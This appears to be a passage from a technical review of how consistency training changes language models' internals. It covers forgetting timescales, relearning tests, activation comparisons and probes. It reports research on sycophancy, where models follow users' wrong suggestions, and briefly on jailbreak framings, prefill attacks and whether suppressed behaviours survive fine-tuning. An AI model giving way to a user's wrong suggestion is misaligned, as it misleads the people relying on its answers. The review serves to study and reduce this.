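This change is within the mechanism and involves about a hundred additional heads. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model more than slightly while keeping its old mechanism. Consistency training might similarly leave the cue's signal unchanged but strengthen whatever already helps the model answer correctly, so that it outweighs that signal.

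### Fast suppression and slow drift

Whether an old ability survives fine-tuning may depend on how long the fine-tuning continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with an artificial grammar in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. Each sequence grows from one symbol, which splits into two, then four, eight and sixteen. In the main setting, each of the 24 symbols can split in six interchangeable ways. The researchers pretrained a transformer on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six ways. The model had to stop writing the omitted forms, but it didn't have to forget how to read them.

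The first measure is how often the model's own sequences use a deleted rule, which starts at one half. The second compares internal states. The researchers take a sequence x, replace one allowed rule with a deleted rule for the same symbol to get Rx, and compute

q = (1/d) × average of ĥ(x) · ĥ(Rx)

where ĥ is the hidden vector near the end of the sequence, with each of its d coordinates standardised. If q is close to 1, the model still treats the two forms as equivalent.

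In runs of up to 10 million steps, the model soon stopped using deleted rules almost entirely, but q stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before it declined. Luo and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict allowed continuations from contexts that contained deleted rules. This ability deteriorated at about the same time as q, so q seems to track information that the model uses.

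The two processes also respond differently to the learning rate, η. The optimiser, Adam, makes each update to a weight roughly η in size. If the updates keep pointing in the same direction, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their signs fluctuate at random, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

t ≈ D/η under a steady push, and t ≈ D²/η² under random drift.

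Tripling the learning rate should make a change three times faster if a steady push causes it, and nine times faster if random drift does. Across three learning rates, the suppression of deleted rules sped up as expected for a steady push, while the decline in q sped up as expected for random drift.

In another test, Luo and colleagues changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The decline in q stayed the same, so continuing to suppress those tokens wasn't the cause. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, made the representations disappear sooner. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the disappearance. With a LoRA adapter, weight decay shrinks the learned correction, so it should act like a pull towards the pretrained weights and help preserve old representations.

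The gap between the change in output and the change in representations was narrower in natural language. Luo and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on mixed English and French text, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it stopped generating French, and soon after step 100, its representations of French began to deteriorate. The researchers also trained two coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use one formatting style, and found a similar gap only in some cases.

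A short fine-tuning run can change behaviour almost completely while old representations remain, and a much longer run may erode them. But the French results suggest that these representations could last only a hundred steps in one model, while the grammar model kept its own for far longer. We therefore can't tell from the length of a consistency run whether the cue's internal effect survived. Training for longer is also a crude way to remove that effect, because random drift can damage anything the training data doesn't help to preserve.

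### When quick relearning is evidence

A capable model can learn many related skills quickly, including ones it never had. This complicates the inference drawn by Jain and colleagues, who treat quick revival as evidence that fine-tuning left an ability largely intact. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without any training signal for moves made in check. When they restored the signal, the models reached a fixed level of skill with less than 1% of the data that an untrained network needed, not counting a brief warm-up. Compared with an untrained network, the models would therefore have appeared to be reviving a skill they had never been taught.

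A fairer control is a model with the same general training and the same starting score that never had the ability. Marosi and Antal compared such models with others that had learned to respond to check and then lost the skill, either through further training without the relevant moves or through deliberate unlearning. The models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as the others needed to regain it.

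A speech experiment found a much smaller advantage. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, as happens to children adopted abroad. Accuracy on the first language fell to about what a model scored with scrambled audio. The models later needed 14.3% fewer steps to learn it again than models with no earlier training on it.

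The table shows how much more training the controls needed. A value of 1 means that having had the ability before gave no advantage.

| Study | Ability | Control's training relative to the model that once had the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Counting a, after pretraining with very few questions about b | About 1.5 |
| Marosi and Antal | Responding to check in chess | 5 to 20 |
| Marosi and Antal | Closing rings in text descriptions of molecules | 4 to 11 |
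| Marosi and Antal | Making verbs agree with subjects | 0.8 to 2.7 |
| Plantinga and colleagues | Recognising a first language | About 1.2 |
| Luo and colleagues | French, after 100 steps of English-only training | Far above 1 |
| Luo and colleagues | French, after 1,000 steps or more | Close to 1 |

A small advantage, such as a ratio of 1.2, shows that something survived but is weak evidence that the ability is intact. In the speech models, the advantage came mostly from the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. The ratio for counting the letter "a" is also modest, even though Jain and colleagues found the wrapper in this case by pruning. Their revival result therefore supports the wrapper claim less strongly than their pruning result does.

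Slow relearning doesn't prove that an ability is gone, either. In the grammar experiment, relearning took longer after more fine-tuning, even while a probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly. For the lowest level of the grammar, a fine-tuned model always needed more steps than an untrained one, because it first had to undo the suppression. Luo and colleagues ran this test on only one model, but it shows that relearning time reflects the strength of the suppression as well as how much of the ability remains.

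Recovery without relevant training data is stronger evidence of a shallow wrapper. Marosi and Antal resumed ordinary training on chess models that had unlearned how to respond to check, still without any training signal for those moves. In models that had unlearned the skill by being trained to increase their loss on it, the share of probability on legal rather than unsafe moves rose to between 81% and 91% within 12 steps. In models that had never learned the skill, that share changed by less than 3 percentage points.

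For a consistency-trained model, the ability being tested is following a cue, such as answering B when the prompt includes "I think it's B". A revival test would retrain the model to follow suggestions and compare it with a model that never followed them, but such a control may be hard to find. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that most models follow suggestions in plain-text prompts even before any assistant training. Fine-tuning one of these models on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a suggestion, was enough to make it follow suggestions in chat format too.

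Researchers could avoid this problem by creating a new cue:

1. Choose a meaningless tag that the model ignores when it appears beside an answer option.
2. Train one copy of the model to choose the tagged option. Train a second copy on the same questions with its usual answers, so that it sees the tag but doesn't learn to follow it.
3. Apply the same consistency training to both copies until the tag no longer changes either one's answers.
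4. Train both copies to follow the tag, and count how many examples each needs to reach the same rate.

If the first copy needs far fewer examples, consistency training left much of the tag-following mechanism in place. The final measurement should use questions that weren't in the retraining data. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a similar precaution in tests of whether a model has really lost knowledge. The retraining texts cover the relevant concept but exclude direct answers to the test questions, so a recovered answer can't simply come from those texts.

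A recently learned response to a tag may be easier to remove than a habit from pretraining, so researchers would also want to test sycophancy itself. They could retrain one copy of the model to choose the user's suggestion and another to choose the option listed after it. Marosi and Antal made a similar comparison in chess, using a real rule and a scrambled one. Models that had never learned to respond to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one, although the two were equally hard for an untrained network. It would be difficult to make the two sycophancy tasks equally hard, because repeating the user's letter is probably easier than working out the next one.

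Even a clear result on relearning speed wouldn't distinguish changed encoding from changed readout. Relearning speed indicates how easily training can restore the behaviour, whereas the two explanations differ over where the cue's effect stops. For example, consistency training might make a few attention heads stop attending to the user's opinion. The opinion would then have no effect at the last position, which is changed encoding. But a little retraining might reverse the change, so a shallow wrapper can sit early in the network.

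### Does the wrapper claim extend to consistency training?

BCT seems to need less new computation than the tasks in these experiments. Counting b was almost new to the model, but whenever the cue is absent, a sycophantic model already computes the answer that BCT trains it to give.

The BCT loss also concentrates on what the cue changes. At each token of the response, the average update pushes the logits in the direction

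p_clean − p_cued

where p_clean is the original model's distribution after the clean prompt and p_cued is the trained model's distribution after the cued prompt. If A has a probability of 73% on the clean prompt and 33% on the cued one, the push towards A is 0.40. For a word whose probability the cue doesn't affect, the average push is zero. Luo and colleagues use a difference of the same form to explain fast suppression. Once the two distributions match, the average push disappears and only random variation between batches remains.

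In principle, training could also make some models much less sycophantic on multiple-choice questions by changing how a few attention heads respond. Gupta and colleagues studied four kinds of cue that point to a wrong option, including a stated opinion and an irrelevant fact. In three of five models, they reset the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the cue, which reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cues had changed. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The same heads had only a modest role in sycophancy in free-form answers.

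Even so, training might not change the heads' own weights. When Gupta and colleagues copied the relevant weights from a pretrained model into its assistant-trained version, the assistant still followed cues about as often. The difference between the two models therefore lay outside those weights, for instance in what other layers feed into the heads. Consistency training could also act through many small changes in other parts of the model.

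The training data could affect whether a wrapper forms. The fine-tuning data in the counting experiment offered an easy shortcut, and so do training pairs in which the user is always wrong, like those Irpan and colleagues describe. With these pairs, the model can keep its sycophantic computation and add a correction that lowers the score of whatever the user suggests. If the wrapper account is right, this correction should be less common after training on random suggestions, which the original BCT study used.

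The main objection is that none of these experiments trained for consistency. In the grammar experiment, the deleted rules were absent from the fine-tuning data, so training put no particular pressure on the model to keep or change its representation of them. In BCT, the training prompts include the cue, so its representation affects the loss from the first step, and training could weaken it directly rather than through random drift. The slow decline in q therefore doesn't imply that BCT would change the cue's representation slowly.

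The objection is stronger for ACT. A wrapper in the last few layers would leave most of the ACT loss in place, because activations in the earlier layers would still differ between the two prompts. ACT could still produce a shallow change to the weights, since a small change to early attention might keep the cue from affecting the shared suffix. But this change would alter the encoding, and the old computation wouldn't continue underneath it the way the counting of "a" did.

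Researchers could test these predictions by running BCT and ACT at several learning rates, without weight decay, and tracking how strongly the cue affects activations in the suffix. If the loss removes this effect directly, tripling the learning rate should make it fade about three times as fast. If it fades about nine times as fast, random drift is the more likely cause, which would mean BCT has suppressed the behaviour without targeting the representation behind it.

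## Comparing activations before and after training

With access to both the original and the trained model, researchers can run the same prompts through each and compare the activations. A clean prompt and its cued version give four vectors at each layer and token position: h₀(clean) and h₀(cued) from the original model, and h_T(clean) and h_T(cued) from the trained one. Comparing different sets of these vectors gives different information about the cue.

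### Measures of change

The ACT loss measures the squared distance between h_T(cued) and h₀(clean), which come from different models as well as different prompts. Their difference therefore has two parts:

h_T(cued) − h₀(clean) = [h_T(cued) − h_T(clean)] + [h_T(clean) − h₀(clean)]

The first bracket is the cue's remaining effect in the trained model. The second is drift, which is how far training moved the activations on the clean prompt. Because of drift, the distance can grow even if the cue's effect disappears. In the earlier two-number example, the original activations were (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0.2, 0.9) on the cued one, so the squared distance between them was 1.45. Later layers computed the score by subtracting the second number from the first. Suppose training moves the activations on both prompts to (2, 1). The cue then has no effect, and the score is 1 on both prompts,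 as it originally was on the clean prompt. But the squared distance from the original clean activations, (1, 0), has risen to 2.

Cosine similarity, which ignores length, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If two vectors share a large component, their cosine similarity can be close to 1 even when their other components differ. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although only their first components match.

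The average shift compares the two models on identical prompts:

Δ = average over prompts x of h_T(x) − h₀(x)

If two training methods have shifts with a high cosine, they moved the activations in similar directions.

None of these measures identifies what content changed. For that, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, which is a small separate network. They train it on many activations from one model to reconstruct each activation vector accurately as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in activation space, and many features have a recognisable meaning, such as refusal phrasing or computer code. Comparing feature strengths before and after training could in principle show whether a feature for "the user has stated an opinion" had weakened.

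### Does lowering one loss lower the other?

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in Gemma 3 4B, so they might teach the model the same thing. To test this, Irpan and colleagues tracked each method's loss while training with the other. The distance between cued and clean activations rose during BCT, although it should have fallen if BCT worked by making those activations more alike. ACT did not meaningfully reduce BCT's cross-entropy loss. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods update the model differently.

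The rise in distance is good evidence that BCT doesn't reproduce the original model's clean activations. It is weaker evidence that the cue still affects the trained model's activations, because the rise could also come from drift. BCT trains on whole responses and can change the activations on every prompt, for instance by making the model use a particular format more consistently. Plotting the distance between h_T(cued) and h_T(clean) would distinguish these explanations, since both vectors come from the trained model.

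The other half of the test is harder to interpret. ACT clearly changed this model's answers to cued prompts, so its small effect on cross-entropy may just mean that cross-entropy is a poor measure of those changes. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and the cue affects only the answer letter, lowering the probability of A from 73% to 33%. Removing the cue's effect completely would reduce the expected loss on that token by

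0.73 ln(0.73/0.33) + 0.27 ln(0.27/0.67) ≈ 0.33

Averaged over the response, the reduction is only about 0.003 per token. BCT might also lower its loss in ways that have little to do with the cue. For example, if the researchers sampled the targets at a low temperature, which favours the most likely words, BCT could lower the loss by making the model more certain of its usual wording.

Gautam and colleagues repeated the test on the same model with four methods and logged all four losses at every training step. Training with ACT, MLPCT or AttCT also reduced the other two methods' losses, while training with BCT mainly reduced its own. The curves looked similar in a second run with a different random seed. The losses have different scales, so only the shapes of the curves are meaningful.

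The overlap between the three activation-level methods is unsurprising. If the residual stream matches its clean version throughout the shared suffix, the MLPs at those positions receive nearly the same inputs and produce nearly the same hidden vectors. The attention patterns should also become more alike, although a head can still attend to the cue's tokens.

Training on outputs can also bring internal states closer together. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to give the same answer to differently phrased versions of a question, with the majority answer as the target. After training, the cosine similarity between activations on the different versions rose on 10 of 11 datasets, by 0.040 on average. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, examples with different correct labels moved slightly further apart,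 so the activations hadn't simply all become alike. However, similarity was measured at the final layer, just before the answer, where similar answers nearly require similar vectors. Even there, agreement can rise while similarity falls. On CB, another dataset of this kind, agreement between versions rose from 46.7% to 50.3% while similarity fell from 0.895 to 0.874.

### Do the methods shift activations in the same direction?

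Gautam and colleagues also compared the average shifts themselves. They recorded Gemma 3 4B's activations at the last prompt token for 300 multiple-choice questions, and looked separately at what attention and the MLP add to the residual stream in each layer.

At layer 13, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT shifted activations in similar directions, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of about 0.75 for attention and 0.79 for the MLP. BCT's shift had a cosine similarity near zero with the other three at both sites, and between −0.22 and −0.45 at the layer 28 MLP. The paper describes BCT as writing a distinct direction into the same residual stream.

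Two controls help rule out coincidence. The first is a set of random vectors scaled to the length of the real shifts. This is an easy standard to beat, because the cosine between two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions is typically only about 0.02. The second is a model that Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with no consistency objective. It is more informative because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so unrelated kinds of training could produce similar shifts. The three activation-level methods produced shifts much more similar to one another than to this model's, so their agreement isn't a general result of fine-tuning.

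It may still follow simply from the methods having reached their targets. On a cued prompt, a model that perfectly satisfies the ACT loss has moved its activation by

h₀(clean) − h₀(cued)

which is the exact reverse of the cue's original effect. MLPCT and AttCT aim at clean states from the same original model, so if all three succeed, their shifts should largely agree. A cosine of 0.75 to 0.79 is good evidence that they made similar corrections to the activations. It doesn't show that they changed the weights in similar ways, because different changes to attention could produce the same correction.

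Comparing BCT's shift with the reverse of the cue's effect would also be useful. If BCT's shift on cued prompts, minus its shift on clean ones, had a high cosine with the reversed effect and a similar length, the cue's effect at that layer would be mostly gone. If the cosine were near zero but the model had learned to resist the cue, the resistance would more likely come from a change in later layers.

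As a second argument for a common mechanism, Gautam and colleagues fitted a linear map at layer 13 that predicts the shift in the MLP's output from the shift in attention's output. The map fitted the three activation-level methods well, but explained only 20% of the variance for the control trained on ordinary instructions. The fit used 96 examples, from 32 prompts and three methods, to predict one 2,560-dimensional vector from another. With so few examples, a regression can fit well without capturing a general rule, even with a penalty on large coefficients. The argument would be much stronger if the map also predicted the shifts on held-out prompts.

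### Had the BCT model learned to resist the cue?

A more serious problem with the claim that BCT uses a distinct direction is that BCT barely reduced sycophancy in this model in the paper's main results. The table shows the biased reasoning rate, where zero means the suggestion has no effect.

| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU questions | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.520 | 0.436 |
| After BCT | 0.524 | 0.418 |
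| After MLPCT | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| After ACT | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| After AttCT | 0.013 | 0.009 |

Gautam and colleagues may well have analysed the same models that appear in the results table. They don't specify this, describing the analysed models only as the four trained variants of Gemma 3 4B, but they used the same 300 questions as in the main experiments. If the models are the same, the analysis compared three that had learned to ignore the suggestion with one that hadn't. The difference in direction might then reflect whether training succeeded rather than two ways of succeeding.

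The choice of prompts could make the problem worse. The cosines are averages over prompts where the original model failed and at least one trained model succeeded. If BCT was as ineffective as the table suggests, the successes came mostly from the other three methods. BCT's shift would then be measured mostly on prompts where its model still gave the suggested answer.

This could even explain the negative cosines at layer 28. Fine-tuning a model on its own responses can make it more confident. If the BCT model became more confident in the suggested answer, its activations near the output might move in roughly the opposite direction to those of models that had switched to the right answer. This is only a guess, but a negative cosine doesn't have to mean BCT found a different solution.

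This objection applies less to the test by Irpan and colleagues, because in their experiments BCT made Gemma 3 4B about as resistant to suggestions as ACT did. However, that result comes from the best of several learning rates, and the paper doesn't specify whether the plotted run used the same one. Repeating the direction analysis on a BCT model that resists suggestions about as well as the ACT model would remove the confound.

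Gautam and colleagues suggest that training along both directions might improve results further. They didn't test this on sycophancy, where each combination paired two activation-level methods. They did combine MLPCT with BCT against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. But BCT alone had already cut the measured effect of these attacks to zero, so the combination could not improve on it. The uncertainty about BCT also affects the paper's steering and patching results, which use the same trained models.

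### How similar is a cosine of 0.96?

When activations before and after fine-tuning are very similar, training can seem to have changed very little. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) tested this impression by fine-tuning separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Chopra compared each copy with the original model at three layers, first using raw activations and then using features from sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on the original model.

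The raw cosine similarity never fell below 0.960, but the similarity between features fell much further. The table gives the values at layer 22, the deepest layer studied, for dictionaries with about 262,000 features.

| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
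| Calling tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for logical inference at this layer, without explaining the difference. Either way, the gap is large.

Part of the explanation is that two vectors with a cosine of 0.96 can still differ considerably. If they have equal length, their difference is √(2 × 0.04) ≈ 0.28 times as long as either vector. A change of that size could easily be larger than the effect of a user's opinion. A component common to most activations can also keep the raw cosine high, as in the example with the two tens. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed vector before computing its features, which can remove much of this common component. To the extent that it does, the feature comparison is more accurate.

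But the dictionary may also exaggerate the change. A feature counts as active only if its strength exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a small drop from 1.05 to 0.95 sets the feature to zero. When many features are near their thresholds, a minor change in the activations can turn many of them on or off. The autoencoder was also trained on the original model's activations, and fine-tuning can produce activations unlike any in that training data. The autoencoder may then describe a simple change with various irrelevant features.

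Chopra argues that because the dictionary stays frozen, any change in the features reflects a real change in the model. Identical activations would indeed give identical features, but that doesn't make the size of a change in features meaningful. A simple control would be to add random noise to the original activations until their raw similarity fell to 0.96, then compute the features. If the features' similarity also fell to about 0.56, the gap would reflect the dictionary's sensitivity more than the effect of fine-tuning. Another check would be to train a new dictionary on activations from both models. Chopra reports neither, so the feature similarity of 0.557 shows that something changed but is a poor guide to how much.

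One of Chopra's conclusions, which matters for jailbreaks, is that training a model to refuse harmful requests affects early layers more than other kinds of fine-tuning do. The evidence is a count of disrupted features, 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The method selects ten features for each unusually disruptive direction, so these counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not the total number of features that changed. Feature similarity after refusal training was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, which suggests that the later layer changed more. These scores come from different dictionaries, which may not be equally sensitive, but they don't support the claim that the early layers changed most.

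None of Chopra's models had consistency training. For a BCT or ACT model, sparse features would be most useful for comparing clean and cued prompts within the trained model. Any mismatch between the old dictionary and the new activations would affect both prompts, so some of the error should cancel. Researchers could then check whether features that respond to the cue in the original model still respond to it after training.

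### Large changes and important changes

A change in activations affects the answer only if later layers respond to it. For a small change, the effect on the score that separates two answers is approximately

change in score ≈ g · (h_T − h₀)

where g is the gradient, which gives the score's sensitivity to each number in the activation. In the two-number example, g is (1, −1). Moving the activation by (1, 1) leaves the score unchanged, whereas moving it by (0.5, −0.5) raises the score by 1, although the second move is only half as long.

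Before studying trained models, Gautam and colleagues added several jailbreak framings to harmful requests that three ordinary chat models refused when asked directly. The framings greatly changed the size of the vectors that attention computes from each token, and shifted attention from the request to the framing. But these changes were nearly the same whether the model complied or refused. The researchers had expected stronger attention to the framing to predict compliance, but it didn't. Since they compared mainly sizes and overall patterns of attention, the vectors' directions could still have differed between compliance and refusal.

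The layers that change most during fine-tuning may also not be the most important. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets per task. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed, then estimated which connections between components the fine-tuned model relied on.

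They made these estimates with edge attribution patching, which compares a normal input with a corrupted one, such as a film review in which a mask replaces the word "tedious". For each connection, the method multiplies the resulting change in the signal by the gradient of the answer's score, much as in the formula above. This approximates the importance of every connection without a separate experiment on each one.

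The important connections were concentrated in relatively few layers, often not the ones where attention had changed most. Li and colleagues say the amount of change correlated only weakly with causal importance, though they don't give a coefficient. To check the estimates, they replaced the signals in the 400 top-ranked connections with those from the corrupted input. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The top-ranked connections therefore matter more than average, but the large effect of random ones suggests that many others matter too.

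This result is a good reason not to look for the effect of consistency training only in the layers that changed most. The result doesn't directly identify which changes caused the new behaviour, because a component can be essential to a task before and after training without changing. A small change to an attention head that carries the user's opinion forward could also remove most sycophancy. In addition, all the fine-tuning in this study was for ordinary tasks, where the model had to learn new outputs rather than ignore a cue.

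Restricting training to certain layers gives more direct evidence about where the changes matter. Irpan and colleagues ran ACT on Gemma 2 2B while updating only the second half of the layers. The model avoided wrong suggestions 60% of the time, compared with 49% before training and 64% when they updated every layer. They conclude that the mechanism behind sycophancy isn't confined to later layers, though training only those layers produced nearly three quarters of the improvement.

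Gautam and colleagues kept adapters in every layer of Gemma 3 4B but applied the AttCT loss only to the last quarter of the layers. The biased reasoning rate on MMLU fell from 0.517 to below 0.001, slightly better than the 0.005 they got by applying the loss to all layers. With the same restriction, MLPCT reached 0.108, somewhat worse than its 0.070 with all layers. These results show that late layers can provide enough of a training signal, but they don't show which layers changed, because training could have matched the late activations by changing attention in much earlier layers.

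## Probes trained before and after fine-tuning

Comparing activations can show that training changed them, but not what information they gained or lost. A probe tests for one chosen property, such as which answer the model favours. If a probe trained on the original model fails on the fine-tuned one, the information may be gone or the model may store it differently. To tell which, researchers need to train a second probe on the fine-tuned model.

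### Four combinations of probe and model

Here, "old" refers to the original model and the probe trained on it, and "new" refers to the fine-tuned model and its probe. Both probes use the same training prompts, labels, layer and token position. Testing each probe on both models, with prompts not used in training, gives four scores. The accuracies below are invented, and guessing would score 0.50.

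| What happened to the property | Old probe, old model | Old probe, new model | New probe, new model | New probe, old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Moved to a new direction | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| One of two copies disappeared | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| No longer linearly readable | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

If the old probe's accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.60 after fine-tuning while the new probe reaches 0.94, the model still contains the information, but in a form that the old probe can't read. If the new probe is at chance too, a linear probe can no longer read the property at that layer and position, although the property may still be encoded non-linearly or be readable elsewhere. If the accuracies stay the same but the model's answers change, fine-tuning has probably changed how the model uses the information to produce answers.

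Testing the new probe on the old model distinguishes two ways fine-tuning could change where a property is represented. The old model may have held two copies of the property in different directions, with the old probe relying mostly on the first. If training erased that copy, the new probe would use the second, so it would also work on the old model. If training instead wrote the property in a direction that didn't carry it before, the new probe would fail on the old model.

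A linear probe trained before fine-tuning can lose accuracy afterward even if the activations still encode the same information in the same direction. The probe computes a score, w · h + b, and predicts "yes" if the score is positive. Suppose it gives +2 to every "yes" prompt and −2 to every "no" prompt, with equal numbers of each, and fine-tuning then adds the same vector to all activations, raising every score by 3. The scores become 5 and 1, which are as far apart as before, but the probe now predicts "yes" for every prompt and is right half the time.

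The area under the curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a random "yes" prompt scores higher than a random "no" prompt, so a uniform shift doesn't affect it. Chance is 0.5, and lower values mean the probe ranks the prompts in reverse. Some researchers convert AUC to d′, the distance between the groups' average scores in standard deviations. A d′ of 1, 2 or 3 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, 0.92 or 0.98.

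Neither accuracy nor AUC measures how large an effect is. In the earlier two-number example, the user's opinion raised the second number from 0 to 0.9. Suppose this number also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training cuts the opinion's effect to 0.3. A threshold halfway between the averages with and without the opinion is still 1.5 standard deviations from each, so a new probe would detect the opinion with 93% accuracy, even though training removed two thirds of its effect. Researchers should also report how far the cue moves the activations along the probe's direction in each model.

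### What to probe for

The presence of a cue in the prompt and the option the user suggested are poor targets for a probe, because a program that only counts words could find either in the text. But if a probe's accuracy at the last prompt position fell to chance after fine-tuning, that would still be evidence that the encoding had changed.

A better target is the model's own answer to the clean prompt, which contains no opinion. Researchers can train the probe only on clean prompts and then apply it to cued ones. Suppose the original model answers A to the clean prompt and B to the cued one. If the probe predicts B on the cued prompt, the opinion has already altered the model's representation of the answer at that layer. If it predicts A, the opinion affects the answer at a later layer or through a direction that the probe doesn't capture. The researchers then repeat the test on the fine-tuned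 model with a new probe, also trained only on clean prompts.

| Original model, cued prompt | Trained model, cued prompt | Where the change probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads B, model answers B | Probe reads A, model answers A | Encoding at this layer |
| Probe reads B, model answers B | Probe reads B, model answers A | Readout |
| Probe reads A, model answers B | Probe reads A, model answers A | After this layer, or in something the probe misses |

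If the user were always wrong, a probe trained on cued prompts could score well by using the suggestion as a shortcut. With two options, it could identify the correct answer from the suggestion alone, since the answer would always be the other option. With four options, ruling out the suggestion would raise the success rate of a guess from 25% to 33%. Choosing suggestions at random removes this shortcut.

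Researchers can also train a probe to predict whether the model will follow the cue, using its actual behaviour as labels. But successful fine-tuning leaves few positive examples. If the fine-tuned model follows 3% of suggestions, 1,000 prompts provide only 30, and a new probe might fail for lack of data. Researchers can check this by training the original model's probe with only 30 positive examples. They can also keep the original labels and test whether the fine-tuned model's representations still distinguish the prompts that used to sway it.

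The wording of a prompt alone may predict these labels. For example, models may follow suggestions more often on difficult questions or when the user claims expertise. A text-only baseline tests for this by training the same kind of classifier on word counts. If the baseline predicts the labels as accurately as the probe, the probe's success doesn't show that the model computes anything beyond the information in the word counts.

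Text classifiers can be hard for probes to beat. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to detect whether a human or an AI wrote German texts. On short chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35, while a classifier based on word frequencies reached 1.73. A probe's advantage can also depend on the test set. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. One asks how to kill a Python process, and another asks how to kill a person. On held-out XSTest prompts, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text classifier. On prompts from another benchmark, the probes reached 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64, so for one model the advantage was only 0.03.

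Reading these properties at the last prompt position makes sense when the model answers immediately, but it may be too early when the model reasons first. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026), four reasoning models answered science questions after conversations in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko generated 20 continuations from each point between sentences to find the sentences that most changed the chance of a correct answer. In one conversation, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. The model favoured the correct answer until it mentioned the tsunami in its reasoning, then favoured the user's answer.

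Across all four models, sycophancy built up gradually during the reasoning instead of being determined by the prompt. A probe for whether the model will follow the cue might therefore do poorly at the end of the prompt even before consistency training, in which case its failure afterwards would not be evidence of a change. Probes on the reasoning itself distinguished sentences that committed the model to the user's answer from those that committed it to the correct one, with 74% to 85% balanced accuracy. Wording is a serious confound here too, since in one model the word "user" was ten times as common in the sycophantic sentences. Duszenko found that the probes beat text-only baselines when the sentences had large effects on the answer.

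Probing the response also requires controlling for what the model writes. A fine-tuned model may write different text, which changes its activations even if it would process any given text as before. Running the original and fine-tuned models on the same saved responses removes this difference. If their probe scores then match, training changed what the model writes more than how it represents text.

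### Probes can survive rotation

A base model has only been pretrained. Developers often turn it into a chat model through instruction tuning, or into a reasoning model through distillation, which trains it on responses from a stronger model. Tsatsos tested whether probes that detect harmful requests still work after these changes. The table gives AUCs on XSTest for four distilled models. "Rotation" is the angle between the old and new models' safety directions, which run from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones.

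| Base model | Old probe, base model | Old probe, distilled model | New probe, distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 35° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 31° |

Probes trained before fine-tuning performed almost as well afterward, although the safety direction rotated by more than 30°. Instruction tuning gave a similar result, with rotations of 17° to 34° and changes in AUC between −0.006 and +0.027.

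Simple geometry explains most of this. If the activations form two equal round clouds and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation d′. A 30° rotation leaves 87%, so if a new probe reached an AUC of 0.93, the old one would still reach about 0.90. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

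The rotation also wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. A large angle between old and new directions is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed a particular concept or that an old probe has stopped working.

The probes' thresholds were less stable than their rankings. With the default threshold, the old probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but alarming requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Yet the AUC on that benchmark changed by no more than about 0.04. An auditor who looked only at the number of flagged prompts could mistake a shift in scores for a change in what the model represents.

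### Role-play and the representation of truth

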